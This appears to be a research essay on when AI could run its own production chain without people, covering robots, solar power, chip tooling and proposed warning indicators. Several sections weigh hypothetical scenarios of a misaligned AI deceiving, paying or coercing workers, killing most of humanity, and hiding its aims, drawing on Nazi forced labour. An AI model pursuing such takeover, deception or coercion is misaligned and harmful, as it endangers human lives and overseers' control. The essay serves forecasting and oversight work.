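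Smaller models do lose some knowledge of obscure facts. *Densing Law of LLMs* (2024) describes a trend of rising ability per parameter (one of the numbers that make up a model). Li (2026), in *Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, says this ability doubles about every three and a half months, but argues that the trend applies to skills such as reasoning and not to stored facts. Li wrote 1,400 questions, many about obscure people and places, and tested models of known size. Newer models were better at reasoning, but they knew no more obscure facts than older models of the same size.

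Running a supply chain takes many obscure facts, such as which valve fits which pump, but a model can look up those it has not memorised. Li cites an estimate that a model stores about two bits of knowledge per parameter. At that rate, everything a trillion-parameter model could store would take up 250 gigabytes, which would fit on many laptops. Losing memorised facts is therefore probably a minor obstacle when the knowledge is written down. A larger model would also lack the unwritten knowledge of technicians.

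### Off-grid solar power

Solar panels and batteries remove the need for the grid, its repair crews and a supply of fuel. A small AI loses little performance by running on them. A top gaming card draws less than 600 watts, so eight ordinary rooftop panels averaging a fifth of their rated output could run it, with a battery for the night.

Industry is harder to power with solar. A large chip factory can draw 100 megawatts around the clock, which would take about 500 megawatts of panels and a very large set of batteries. Solar farms of that size exist, but people build them, and the AI would eventually have to build its own and make the panels, batteries and inverters. Panels are much easier to make than chips, and there are several kinds, so power would probably not be the last stage to be automated by this route.

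### Rebuilding from one chip

Byrnes combines these substitutes in a scenario where all humans have died and a brilliant AI is left with only a solar-powered chip and two robots. He accepts that its growing workforce of copies and robots would take a long time to be able to run a semiconductor supply chain, but he thinks it would have enough time.

As evidence about robots, he notes that students have built fingerless, remotely controlled ones for about $20,000 that can vacuum, make coffee and cook a meal. Good engineers can also make impressive mechanical hands from widely available parts. These examples suggest that a clever operator can do a lot with a crude body, which supports Cotra's view that robots mainly lack better software. But making coffee is much easier than rebuilding an electric motor, and the students could buy new parts from shops.

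The main reply is that chips, panels and robots all come from modern industry and would decay without its logistics. One critic expected the equipment to stop working within weeks or months. He thought AI systems that had not first automated the economy would need at least 300 to 3,000 years to produce robots on their own, because they would have little computing power and easily accessible resources would be gone. He gave no calculation for these estimates, and he is the commenter who conceded once he noticed the solar panel.

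The argument about resources is weaker than it sounds. Cities already contain enormous amounts of steel, copper and aluminium, and recycling these metals usually takes less energy than making them from ore. But scrap is much less useful for chipmaking materials such as photoresist, which spoils in storage, or ultra-pure quartz.

Another critic doubts that the robots could multiply, because each generation built from scrap would be less reliable and less precise, and building it would wear out the robots that made it. Suppose the first robot builds three successors in its lifetime, and robots in each later generation build 20 per cent fewer than those in the generation before. By the sixth generation, each robot would build slightly less than one successor on average. The population would peak at about 26 for every robot at the start and then decline.

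Quality need not fall like this at first. A robot built from car motors uses factory-made parts, so it need not inherit its predecessor's worn gears. The AI could also learn from its mistakes and build better robots. The critic's point is stronger once the good scrap runs out and the robots have to make their own bearings, motors and chips. They then need nearly complete closure, and nobody has shown that a small group of robots could achieve it.

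Byrnes is probably right that decay would not stop a well-prepared AI within months, but the AI would still need robots that can repair and copy themselves. Older chips, salvage and solar power would not remove this need. Simpler lithography could shorten the wait for toolmakers, but every route that uses machines like today's needs something that can repair them.

### Biological and molecular machinery

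A technology that grew and repaired itself might avoid even that requirement. Cotra suggests in Planned Obsolescence that AI systems might eventually run inside microscopic machines similar to bacteria, which could copy themselves within hours from common elements such as carbon and oxygen. This would remove the need for chip factories, toolmakers, and most mines and refineries.

The human brain is living matter that computes using only about 20 watts. Byrnes concludes that it must be possible to grow brain-like computers in vats from plants and oxygen, though his rebuilding scenario does not rely on this. The existence of brains shows that physics allows such a computer, but not whether anybody could design one that runs an existing AI, or how long that would take.

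Current experiments are a long way from it, and they add stages instead of removing them. Popular Science's *Lab-grown human brain tissue used to control robot* describes tissue that helps steer small robots. Researchers have to grow the tissue from stem cells and attach it to a chip with electrodes, so the system needs a tissue laboratory as well as a chip factory.

Very small robots depend on chip factories too. GRASP Lab's *Penn and Michigan Create World’s Smallest Programmable, Autonomous Robots* describes swimming robots that can run for months on light. Each carries its computer, sensors and solar panels on a chip a fraction of a millimetre across. TechSpot's *Researchers build world's smallest autonomous robots* reports that each robot's panels generate 75 nanowatts. An H100 can draw about nine billion times as much. The robots cannot build copies of themselves, so they are not an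 early version of what Cotra describes.

In their debate, Cotra and Lee disagreed about how soon a better technology might come. Cotra thinks a biologically inspired technology could plausibly arrive before robots can run the supply chain. In her scenario, superintelligent systems in a data centre might direct people and robots in laboratory research until they had small machines that copied themselves. She finds it hard to justify giving this a very low probability.

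Lee thinks enough clever AI would probably find a solution, but that it might take a new paradigm and decades of development. He compares the problem to flight. Aeroplanes outperform birds in some ways, but engineers are still far from building a machine that flies as efficiently as a bird and can land on a branch. They also don't know how to manufacture a finger that heals after a cut.

The comparison with birds is a good reason to doubt quick success, since engineers have had living examples to study for as long as they have built aircraft. It is less convincing for an AI that could do research much faster than people, although experiments on living material would still take time. Because T depends on the earliest route, the significance of Lee's estimate of decades also depends on when robots will be ready. A technology that takes thirty years will not bring independence forward if robots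 can run the chain in ten, but it could if they need fifty.

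## The objection from coerced, deceived or paid workers

Every route based on machines like today's needs repairs that people can already do. An AI that kept enough people working, by paying, deceiving or forcing them, would therefore not have to wait for capable robots. It would depend on human labour, but it might not need the workers' consent, and they might not know what they were working for.

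### The human requirement

How hard it would be to coerce, deceive or pay the workers depends on how many people the AI production chain needs, what skills they must have and where they must be. A thousand labourers on one site would be much easier to hire, fool or guard than a thousand specialists at 500 sites.

In the debate between Cotra and Lee, Cotra guessed that today's AI population needs tens of millions of people. She did not explain the figure or say whether it includes the farmers and doctors who support the other workers. She thinks the threat changes as the number falls. An AI that needed a million workers would have to control something like the workforce of a small country, but if it needed only thousands or hundreds, "a small number of coerced people or willing defectors" would become important in takeover scenarios.

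The work may require less skill before it requires fewer people. Cotra asked Lee to imagine a thousand people sustaining an AI population through unskilled physical work, wearing cameras and earpieces so that the AI could direct them. None of them would need a fab technician's training. Rodriguez, introducing an interview with the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo, describes a similar stage before a robot economy, in which superintelligent systems coach unskilled workers through construction jobs by phone. But the people ASML guided through headsets during the pandemic were trained engineers, and a novice with perfect instructions would still need practice to splice an optical fibre or seat a vacuum seal.

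Lee agrees that an AI with willing human bodies could run a whole society a decade or more before robots could do everything people do, though he hopes nobody would put up with it. But he thinks a thousand people would be far too few. If a thousand bodies were enough, the AI could use humanoid robots that broke down every week and keep repairing or replacing them. Cotra replies that she meant thousands of people doing the odd jobs left over in nearly automatic factories, alongside millions of robots. Lee still disagrees, because those jobs are scattered across the world. He does not know whether the total would be millions or hundreds of millions.

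Lee was describing a modern civilisation with all its products. An AI population could manage with fewer products and make far less of each, but cutting output does not reduce the number of different jobs by much. If each of ASML's 5,000 suppliers needed just four people to cover its shifts, that would take 20,000 people in total, however few scanners the AI population needed.

The AI would also need people to feed, house and treat the workers. Suppose that keeping one worker and a family alive takes 0.6 of another worker's time. A thousand workers then need 600 more, who need another 360, and so on, for a total of 2,500 workers. If half the population is too young, old or ill to work, the total population is 5,000. It would be smaller if the AI needed people for only a few years, because it could feed them partly from stored food and nobody would have to raise and train their successors.

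### Payment

Paying workers requires fewer new powers than coercing or deceiving them. Miners, technicians and line crews are already paid to keep AI running, and few of them have any reason to ask about an AI's goals. An AI that controlled money could employ them through ordinary companies.

An AI that paid its workers would still need banks to move the money, courts to enforce its contracts and shops where workers could spend their wages, and people run all of these. A government that became suspicious could freeze the accounts. Workers could also strike, as Samsung's chip workers threatened to do, or demand more if they were hard to replace.

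If most people died, money would soon be worthless, and the AI would have to compensate its workers with food, medicine and protection. If it controlled the only supply of these, the workers could hardly refuse, and the arrangement would be closer to coercion than to employment.

### Deception

An AI that relied on deceiving workers would have to hide its aims, but it often would not need to hide the work itself. A quartz miner, for example, cannot tell which AI will run on the finished chip and has no reason to care.

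Cotra notes in Planned Obsolescence that AI systems could become self-sufficient partly by manipulating or coercing some people into providing the infrastructure, perhaps in secret. Her example is *AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario by Kokotajlo and several co-authors, in which people build factories and robots for a misaligned AI that they believe shares their goals. The scenario is fiction, so it is not evidence that the deception would work, but it only requires people to build what they already want to build.

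Deception's main weakness is that discovery can end it everywhere at once. Suppose each person who sees enough to become suspicious has a 1 in 1,000 chance per year of learning the truth and convincing others. With 100 such people, the secret has a 90 per cent chance of lasting a year. With 1,000 the chance is 37 per cent, and with 10,000 it is less than 0.01 per cent. An AI could improve its odds by dividing the work so that few people saw much of it.

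During the Second World War, German arms makers often hid the purpose of the work from their forced workers because the Nazis feared sabotage, according to Bildung NS-Zwangsarbeit's *Workplaces and Working Conditions*. The workers knew anyway that they were making weapons for use against their own countries. Similarly, an AI that had killed most people could not hide the deaths from the survivors. But it might hide its own part in them, and the survivors might work hard for an AI that they thought was helping them rebuild.

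### Recruiting the right people

AI Impacts considers whether an AI could enslave or perfectly persuade the people with the relevant skills until it learned those skills itself. The post accepts that this is possible, but argues that getting all of them to cooperate would be much harder than persuading a smaller group the AI selected.

If one person in a thousand would gladly serve an AI, there would be about eight million such people in the world, but a fab with 300 technicians would probably employ none of them. The AI would have to win over the technicians it needed, or move willing people to the fab and train them. AI Impacts' reply therefore depends on skills being scarce. If cameras and earpieces could turn any willing person into a passable technician, the AI could choose its workforce.

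The reply also depends on how well AI can persuade people it has not selected, and there is now good evidence on that. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 people and nearly 19,000 text conversations. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a British policy from 0 to 100, chatted with an AI or a human who argued for it, and then rated their agreement again. A typical conversation lasted 14 minutes, and the researchers did not tell participants whether their partner was an AI or a human.

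The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions, who had three weeks' notice, about eight hours of paid preparation and a chance of winning £1,000. The AI systems still raised agreement by 4.6 points more than the debaters, 5.9 points more than professional canvassers and 8.2 points more than randomly chosen members of the public. Among people who had opposed the policy, 48 per cent supported it after talking to an AI, compared with 24 to 34 per cent after talking to a human, depending on the group of persuaders.

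The fourth experiment measured behaviour by letting participants give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children after a conversation about the charity. Compared with a chat on an unrelated subject, the AI raised the average donation by 21 pence and professional canvassers raised it by 7 pence.

Speed seems to explain much of the AI's advantage in changing opinions. It made about 37 checkable claims per conversation. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited it to human message lengths and typing speeds, it made about 12 and did no better than debaters with extra coaching. Participants were also bad at noticing falsehoods. Whether they felt that their partner had lied was almost unrelated to the share of the partner's claims that were wrong. This result is relevant to deception, but the conversations were about public policy, where most people have little first-hand knowledge. A technician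 would find it easier to spot a false claim about the machine in front of them.

The effects mostly faded. When the researchers contacted the participants again in September 2026, typically ten months after the policy conversations, the AI's effect on opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9 among those who replied. The effect on donations was no longer detectable after four and a half months.

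The study is better evidence that an AI could recruit some willing helpers than that it could win over every specialist it needed and keep them. Giving away part of a small bonus is very different from repairing power lines for years, perhaps against the interests of one's own family. The participants had also volunteered to take part in online studies. But an AI directing people through earpieces would talk to them all day, and nobody has tested whether repeated conversations prevent the effect from fading.

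### Forced labour in wartime Germany

The best-documented case of forced labour in a modern industrial economy is Germany in the Second World War. Herbert, in *Forced Laborers in the Third Reich*, counts 7.6 million foreign civilians and prisoners of war working there in the summer of 1944, more than a quarter of the workforce. Germany had brought most of them by force. In occupied Soviet territory some people volunteered at first, but by August 1941 recruiters reported that almost no one was still volunteering, and the authorities relied increasingly on raids, arrests and arson.

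Herbert concludes that German farming and industry would have collapsed by 1942 at the latest without foreign labour. The International Labour Office's *The Exploitation of Foreign Labour by Germany* (1945) also finds that Germany could not have fought for so long without it, though it calls forced labour only a partial solution to the labour shortage. Coercing millions of people can therefore keep an industrial economy running for several years, which is a serious problem for the assumption that an AI would need willing workers.

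#### Productivity

Forced workers often produced very little, mainly because their captors starved and exhausted them. At the end of 1942 about one in six Soviet miners in Germany was unfit for work, and the others averaged 37 per cent of a German miner's output. The workshop at Buchenwald concentration camp needed nearly six times as many workers as a private company to make the same number of rifles.

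These figures do not isolate the effect of coercion. After the defeat at Stalingrad in early 1943, the authorities tied food rations to performance and introduced training, and output improved considerably. An AI that fed its captives properly might avoid the worst losses.

Aircraft and engine manufacturers also divided complicated jobs into a few repeated movements, so that concentration camp prisoners could do them after brief training (Hachtmann 2010, *Fordism and Unfree Labour*). About 36,000 prisoners worked in the aircraft industry in early 1944. William Werner, a manager who had studied American factories, wanted assembly lines because one person's absence would stop the whole line, making it easy to identify and punish the person responsible.

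This method would not help an AI much with repairs, which vary too much to divide into a few movements. When a difficult repair takes a long time, a supervisor also cannot easily tell whether the mechanic is stalling.

#### Guards and sabotage

Forced workers needed guards, who could otherwise have worked or fought. Using prisoners increased BMW's plant security staff by a third. In rocket production the authorities planned one guard for every five prisoners, though Hachtmann notes that firms often could not find enough guards.

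Coercion therefore increases the number of people an AI would need. If coerced workers produced 37 per cent as much as free ones, it would need about 2,700 of them to replace a thousand free workers, plus 540 guards at one guard for every five workers. Machines could do some of the guarding. An AI could watch every worker constantly through cameras, at far less cost than the SS, which ran the camps. But watching people doesn't stop them from leaving, so the AI would also need some physical means of force.

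Nobody has a reliable figure for sabotage, because the most successful sabotage looked like bad work. At the underground factory that built V-2 rockets, the SS hanged roughly 200 prisoners for alleged sabotage, by a common estimate, yet the factory produced thousands of rockets. The International Labour Office wrote in 1945 that resistance by workers and their families may have changed the course of the war, but it had incomplete information, and its admiration for the resisters may have led it to overestimate their effect. Herbert, who had much better records, judges the programme a success from the rulers' point of view.

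Hachtmann adds that prisoners became more willing to commit sabotage after the Allied landings in Normandy, when German defeat looked close. People forced to work for an AI might instead see their prospects worsen over time. If they were building the robots that would replace them, success would remove the AI's reason to keep them alive. Some would probably sabotage the robots for that reason, while others might work hard in the hope of surviving a little longer.

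#### What made the system possible

The Nazi regime had advantages that an AI might lack. Nearly three-quarters of the workforce was German, and several hundred thousand Germans directly helped to organise foreign labour, in jobs such as supervisor and camp cook. Herbert thinks the system worked largely because so many Germans accepted the role the regime gave them. An AI would need a similar group of human collaborators, or machines that could do their work.

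Germany also used workers whom other countries had raised and trained. It sent pregnant Soviet women and Soviet workers' children under 15 back east, and from 1942 it deported about 20,000 more Soviet civilians to Germany every week. In the concentration camps of 1943 and 1944, prisoners stayed fit for work for only one to two years on average. An AI that had killed everyone except its workers could not replace exhausted ones this way, so it would have to keep them healthy.

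Skilled prisoners were harder to replace even in the camps, and Herbert finds that their conditions really improved only when they were hard to replace. An AI that depended on a few hundred specialists would have a strong reason to treat them well. It would also be vulnerable if they collectively refused to work, though they might find that difficult to organize if they worked at distant sites and the AI controlled their communications.

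### Control and extinction

An AI's dependence on human labour is already a weak restraint on it taking control, and the restraint is weaker still if the AI can pay, deceive or coerce workers. A general strike could still bring down an AI that ruled this way, but only if enough workers understood what was happening and were willing to risk the consequences.

The AI would have to keep even captive workers alive, so the restraint on extinction would remain. But coercion would allow it to kill almost everyone else. If it needed 30 million people, they would make up less than half of one per cent of humanity. Sparing only those people would be very difficult today, since they live among everyone else and rely on others for food and medicine. It would be much easier if the AI needed only 5,000 people and could bring them to a few sites.

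German history also gives a reason to doubt that dependence would always restrain an AI. By the end of 1941, Germany had captured 3.3 million Soviet soldiers, and more than half died of hunger, cold or exhaustion or were murdered. The regime had ruled out using them as workers in Germany, partly for racial reasons and partly because it was certain of a quick victory. It changed its mind that November, but by March 1942 only 160,000 had gone to work there. In the autumn of 1943 the SS shot 17,000 Jewish workers from its own arms factories near Lublin, just as those factories were increasing production.

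An AI might not share the regime's hatred, but it could make the same mistake about how soon it would need people. Germany survived that mistake for a time by seizing other workers, but an AI that killed everyone too early would have no one left to seize. The RAND team estimates that humanity might still recover if the AI kept even a few thousand people alive to work.

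## Which indicators follow from the argument

Early warning of self-sufficient AI can be misleading if it relies on the average share of human work that machines have taken over across the stages of the chain. This table uses invented figures to show how.

| Human work removed (%, invented) | Today | Five leaders finish | Only toolmakers improve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mining | 95 | 100 | 95 |
| Refining | 97 | 100 | 97 |
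| Chip factories | 98 | 100 | 98 |
| Toolmakers | 60 | 60 | 88 |
| Power | 90 | 100 | 90 |
| Data centres | 92 | 100 | 92 |
| Mean | 88.7 | 93.3 | 93.3 |
| Minimum | 60 | 60 | 88 |

When the five leading stages become fully automatic, the mean rises from 88.7 to 93.3 per cent. Toolmakers still need as many people as before, so the chain would still stop without those people. In the last column, only toolmakers make progress. The mean rises by the same amount, and only the minimum differs between the two cases.

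Weighting the average by employment could make it more misleading. If toolmaking were 60 per cent automated and employed 2 per cent of the chain's workers, and every other stage were fully automatic, the weighted average would be 99.2 per cent. The weighted average does track how much human labour the chain still needs, and so roughly how many people an AI would have to pay, deceive or coerce. But the structure of the bottlenecks, which Gans and Goldfarb recommend using for forecasts about jobs, is a better guide to the date of independence.

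### Problems with the minimum

Under Amdahl's law, a rule from computing, a job can never get more than ten times faster if a tenth of it can't be sped up. In *Couldn’t the Amdahl’s Law argument work in the opposite direction*, a commenter on the scenario *AI 2027* reads each of its milestones as a claim about the weakest capability, which holds back the rest. A "superhuman coder", for example, has to beat every research engineer at every pure engineering task, including the one hardest for AI.

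A minimum is a good test of whether automation is complete, but it is harder to use for measuring progress, partly because it depends on how finely analysts divide the chain. Suppose they split toolmaking, at 60 per cent, into four equally weighted parts: mirrors at 30 per cent, lasers at 55, assembly at 65 and testing at 90. The average for toolmaking is still 60, but the minimum for the whole chain drops to 30 without any change in the factories. If they kept dividing until each entry was a single task, the minimum would probably be zero until machines had started on every task.

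The minimum can also stay flat for years and then jump. Suppose repair is the slowest task at all six stages and people do all of it. A company spends five years improving a general-purpose robot from completing 50 per cent of repairs to 99 per cent, but no plant buys it because one botched repair in a hundred costs too much. The minimum stays at zero during those years, even though most of the technical progress happens then. When the robot reaches 99.9 per cent, plants at every stage install it, and the minimum rises sharply within a couple of years.

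In that example the minimum lags because it records deployment. Whether the lag matters depends on what the indicator is for. *AGI is not a milestone* argues that reaching a capability threshold has little immediate effect, because industries need many further innovations before they can use the technology, and they adopt it only as fast as human institutions allow. That is a good argument for watching deployment to judge how soon AI will change the economy. It is less convincing as a guide to self-sufficiency, because an AI with enough robots and a long enough buffer could finish the deployment itself after the people had gone, without waiting for regulators or cautious managers.

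Finally, the minimum ignores finished stages. In the middle column of the table, an AI could put all its spare robots to work on toolmaking, but in the right-hand column it would have to deal with six unfinished stages at once. The right-hand chain might therefore take longer to complete, even though its minimum is better.

### Better ways to report weak links

Fixing the list of stages in advance would deal with the problem of how to divide the supply chain, as long as analysts compared the minimum only with earlier values for the same list. They could also report the two or three weakest stages instead of just the weakest, and how fast each is improving.

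A useful measure of that speed is how quickly the remaining human work shrinks. In the invented figures, toolmakers have 40 per cent of their human work left and the power stage has 10 per cent. If the toolmakers' remainder halved every year and the power stage's every five years, both would have about 7 per cent left after two and a half years, and power would be the weaker link from then on. This calculation can show that the order is about to change, but it can't give a date for full automation, because a number that keeps halving never reaches zero.

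Capability trials should be reported alongside the deployment figures. A useful trial would give a machine a whole job under ordinary conditions, such as servicing a worn etching chamber, and count it as a success only if the next wafers met the factory's standard. Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job* applies a similar rule to office work, counting tasks from the writer's own job as done only if the results were good enough to use. When asked to move an article onto two websites, an AI agent did part of the task but handled the footnotes badly. The writer gave AI a 50 per cent chance of doing the whole task by mid-2028 but did not expect to be out of work by early 2029, so passing a few trials is not enough to show that AI can replace a worker.

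Deployment shows which stages already run without people, while trials show which ones an AI might be able to take over if it had to. A wide gap between the two would be a warning that independence could come much faster than the deployment record suggests.

### A scorecard for each stage

A usable scorecard would have a row for every stage and five columns. The first column is human hours per unit of output, including contractors' hours, with separate counts for operators, mechanics and builders. Western Australia's iron ore mines have about 75 workers on site per million tonnes sold. At 2,000 hours a year each, that is nine minutes of work per tonne. Builders need a separate count because the total would fall if companies stopped opening new mines, even if no machine improved.

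The second column is the output that continues when people withdraw. It comes closest to a direct test of adequacy. Hours of labour can't substitute for it, because a fab that had automated 98 per cent of its human work might still produce nothing once the last 2 per cent stopped. To fill in this column, a plant would send everybody home, including staff in remote control rooms, and record its output after a day, a month and a year. Short tests overstate how well the machines run without people, because little wears out in a day.

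The remaining columns are the buffer, the substitutes that would let an AI avoid the stage, and the number and dispersal of essential workers. Here is how the row for toolmakers might look, using lithography machines as the example:

| Column | Entry for lithography machines |
|---|---|
| Human hours per unit | About 210,000 per machine ASML sold in 2024, counting research and servicing but not suppliers |
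| Output with people withdrawn | Probably none, since people assemble, test and install the machines |
| Buffer | Decades, if something can service the scanners that fabs already own |
| Substitutes | Older deep-ultraviolet scanners, which other firms also make; perhaps electron beams |
| Essential workers | Unknown; some of ASML's 44,000 employees and some staff at each of more than 5,000 suppliers |

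The first figure assumes that each of the 105 employees per machine works 2,000 hours a year. It is an average over very different products, and it includes research work, much of which would be unnecessary for an AI that only copied existing scanners.

Even so, the row is more informative than a single percentage. Toolmaking looks very bad in the first two columns and fairly safe in the third. The power stage would look nearly the opposite, because machines do most of the routine control but an untended grid might fail within a day.

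Adding the columns into one score would have the same problem as taking the mean, because a long buffer could offset a missing repair crew. It would be better to check whether each stage can run without people or has a buffer that would outlast the time an AI needs to automate it, and to publish a list of the stages that meet neither condition.

### The signs Cotra and Lee would watch

In the debate between Cotra and Lee, Clara Collier asked what they would expect to see within two or three years if Cotra's ten-year forecast were on track. Both would watch humanoid robots. Cotra wants to track the quality of robot hands and the number of humanoids that companies make over time. She would also like to know why good hands don't exist yet. If somebody could build an excellent hand for $100 million, the obstacle would be cost, which usually falls as production grows. The obstacle would be more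 serious if nobody could build one at any price.

She would track the software through benchmarks. She mentions a Google DeepMind advance in general-purpose robotics, with videos of robots coping with slight changes in their surroundings. She expects that technology to improve noticeably over the next couple of years, and if it stagnated, she would push back her forecast for the robot path.

Lee would track how many humanoid robots there are, what they can do, what they cost and how easily they can be repaired. A rapid rise in their number would count against his view even if the robots were mediocre. But if robotics advanced quickly while companies made very few humanoids, he would conclude that people were keeping an essential role. Cotra, by contrast, would count any machine that took over part of the chain as progress, including a fixed robotic arm. Lee considers the spread of such machines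 weak evidence about the last few per cent of each job, which he expects people to keep doing.

Few of the humanoid robots behind the recent jump in shipments do factory work, although the jump resembles the sign Lee described. The number that keep working in factories for a year without human supervision would be a better indicator than total shipments, which include robots used for things like dancing that don't help make chips.

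Growth in parts manufacturing can signal a rise in robot production before the robots are built. Epoch AI's *How fast could robot production scale up* estimates that the supply of high-precision reducers, the gears that let a small motor move a heavy arm slowly and accurately, currently limits humanoid production to about 500,000 a year. If production doubled every year from 50,000 in 2026, it would pass that limit in 2030, so gear makers would have to expand before then. New factories usually take 10 to 12 months to build in China and more than two years in most Western countries, so their construction would be visible well before the robots arrived.

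None of these signs would warn of the biological route. A scorecard row for alternative routes could record whether anyone has built an artificial system that copies itself from raw materials, and how much outside help it needed.

### Mapping the chain and counting essential people

Cotra most wants a detailed map of what people and machines do at every step of the supply chain, from TSMC's fabs to the power plants. It would show how many workers, machines and power plants it takes to sustain an AI population of millions. She would use it to estimate how many people could die today without affecting the AIs, and then track how that number changed. Her guess that the chain now needs tens of millions of people would be the first thing to check.

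The number of people who could die is hard to relate to the number the chain needs. Suppose a plant has ten mechanics and could keep running with any two of them. No single mechanic is essential, and the plant could lose eight, but it would stop if it lost all ten. The effect also depends on which people are lost. Losing eight mechanics from this plant might do no harm, but losing the only mechanic at each of eight other plants would stop all eight. The useful figure is therefore the smallest crew with the right skills at each site, summed over all sites, plus the people who keep those crews alive.

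Globaia's atlas and *AI supply chain country report* (Liu and Turobov, 2026) already map the chain's structure. The report divides the chain into 14 layers and 137 elements and examines the positions that 47 countries and territories hold in it. It distinguishes between where companies have their headquarters and where production happens. Swiss companies, for example, are linked to nine positions, but production in Switzerland accounts for only one. Vietnamese companies are linked to one position, and production in Vietnam accounts for four.

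That distinction matters for counting essential people, since a mechanic has to be where the machines are. A count based on headquarters would put some of Vietnam's workers in other countries. Liu and Turobov are interested in national policy and bargaining power, but their list of elements could provide the basic structure for Cotra's map. Someone would then need to find the smallest workable crew for each element. The minimum over 137 elements would probably be lower than the minimum over six stages, so the two minimums would not be comparable.

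### Cotra's forecasts for the six milestones

In *Six milestones for AI automation*, Cotra (2026) also forecast when machines will reach adequacy, parity and supremacy in both AI research and AI production. She wrote in April that AI research seemed very close to adequacy. She expected it to get there within a couple of years and would not have been very surprised if it already had. Another couple of years could bring parity, when AI would in effect add millions of researchers to today's thousands. She thought the faster progress would then lead to supremacy in research within one more year.

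Production comes later in her account. The AIs that emerged from this process could probably learn physical skills from far less data than today's systems need. Reaching adequacy in production, and then parity and supremacy, would mainly require installing AI in enough places and building enough robots for it to control. In January she had written that self-sufficient AI might exist within five years.

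These forecasts may already be out of date. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) discusses a November report on Anthropic by her employer, METR. She did not work on the report. METR's investigators found that Anthropic's AI capabilities improved about twice as fast in the year to October 2026 as in the year before, and judged that automation was probably the main reason the faster pace was continuing. Cotra thinks that, taken naively, the report points to much shorter timelines than most outside researchers have projected.

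Faster AI research doesn't imply an equal speedup in production. Cotra thinks doubling overall progress in AI software may have required making researchers about ten times faster, because progress also depends on computing power for experiments and training. Production also depends on robots and factories, which take time to build. Research automation is therefore a useful early sign of automation in the production chain, but a poor measure of how far that automation has progressed.

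Supremacy in production would come too late to serve as a warning. Cotra expects that by then every country would rely entirely on an automated military, and that AI systems could easily take over the world if they wanted to. Adequacy would come early enough to act on, but outsiders may not notice it unless somebody runs the trials.

### What existing statistics can supply

Robot density, which the International Federation of Robotics publishes for many countries, is the number of industrial robots per 10,000 manufacturing workers. It gives a rough idea of how quickly factories are automating. But it leaves out mines and power lines, and it mostly counts robot arms, so it misses the driverless trucks of the Pilbara and the ceiling vehicles in a fab. It also doesn't measure which tasks still need people. A factory with 1,000 workers could double its density by going from 100 robots to 200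 and still depend on the same 40 mechanics.

Employment statistics are more useful for the first column of the scorecard. Some, including those of the US Bureau of Labor Statistics, divide an industry's workers by occupation, which separates mechanics from machine operators. But they count the people employers have, which can be many more than they need, and they include workers whose customers have nothing to do with AI, such as most copper miners. Statistical offices also withhold figures that would reveal an individual company's data, which can hide the narrowest links, such as the two companies that mine quartz at Spruce Pine.

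Company filings can fill part of that gap. They are the source of figures such as ASML's staff and sales, and they usually give the value of inventories. But they seldom show how many days of production those inventories would cover, or which employees a plant could not run without. Small private suppliers may publish very little.

Governments could collect much of the rest. In 2021 the US Department of Commerce asked companies about their chip supplies and found that the median buyer's stock had fallen from 40 days' worth in 2019 to less than five. A similar survey could cover spare parts, fuel and minimum crews. SEMI, which helped publish the Korean white paper on maintenance, could repeat that paper's survey every year and ask which repairs robots had completed.

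Only a plant's owner can send everyone home to test how long it runs without people, and at a fab that test could be ruinously expensive. Much of the evidence will therefore come from strikes, storms and evacuations, if somebody records how long each machine kept running and what stopped it. Owners' reports may be unreliable, because a chipmaker might exaggerate its automation to impress investors or weaken a union, and play down its dependence on a few technicians so that they don't ask for more money.

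Independent investigators could check such claims from inside, as METR did at Anthropic. But that kind of access can limit what they publish, and the public version of METR's report omits most of the evidence the investigators found most informative. The case for secrecy is stronger for essential workers, because a public list of the few hundred people the chain most depends on would be very useful to anyone who wanted to coerce them, including an AI. Publishing the number of essential workers at each stage, without names or sites, would still let outsiders see whether the chain was coming to need fewer people.
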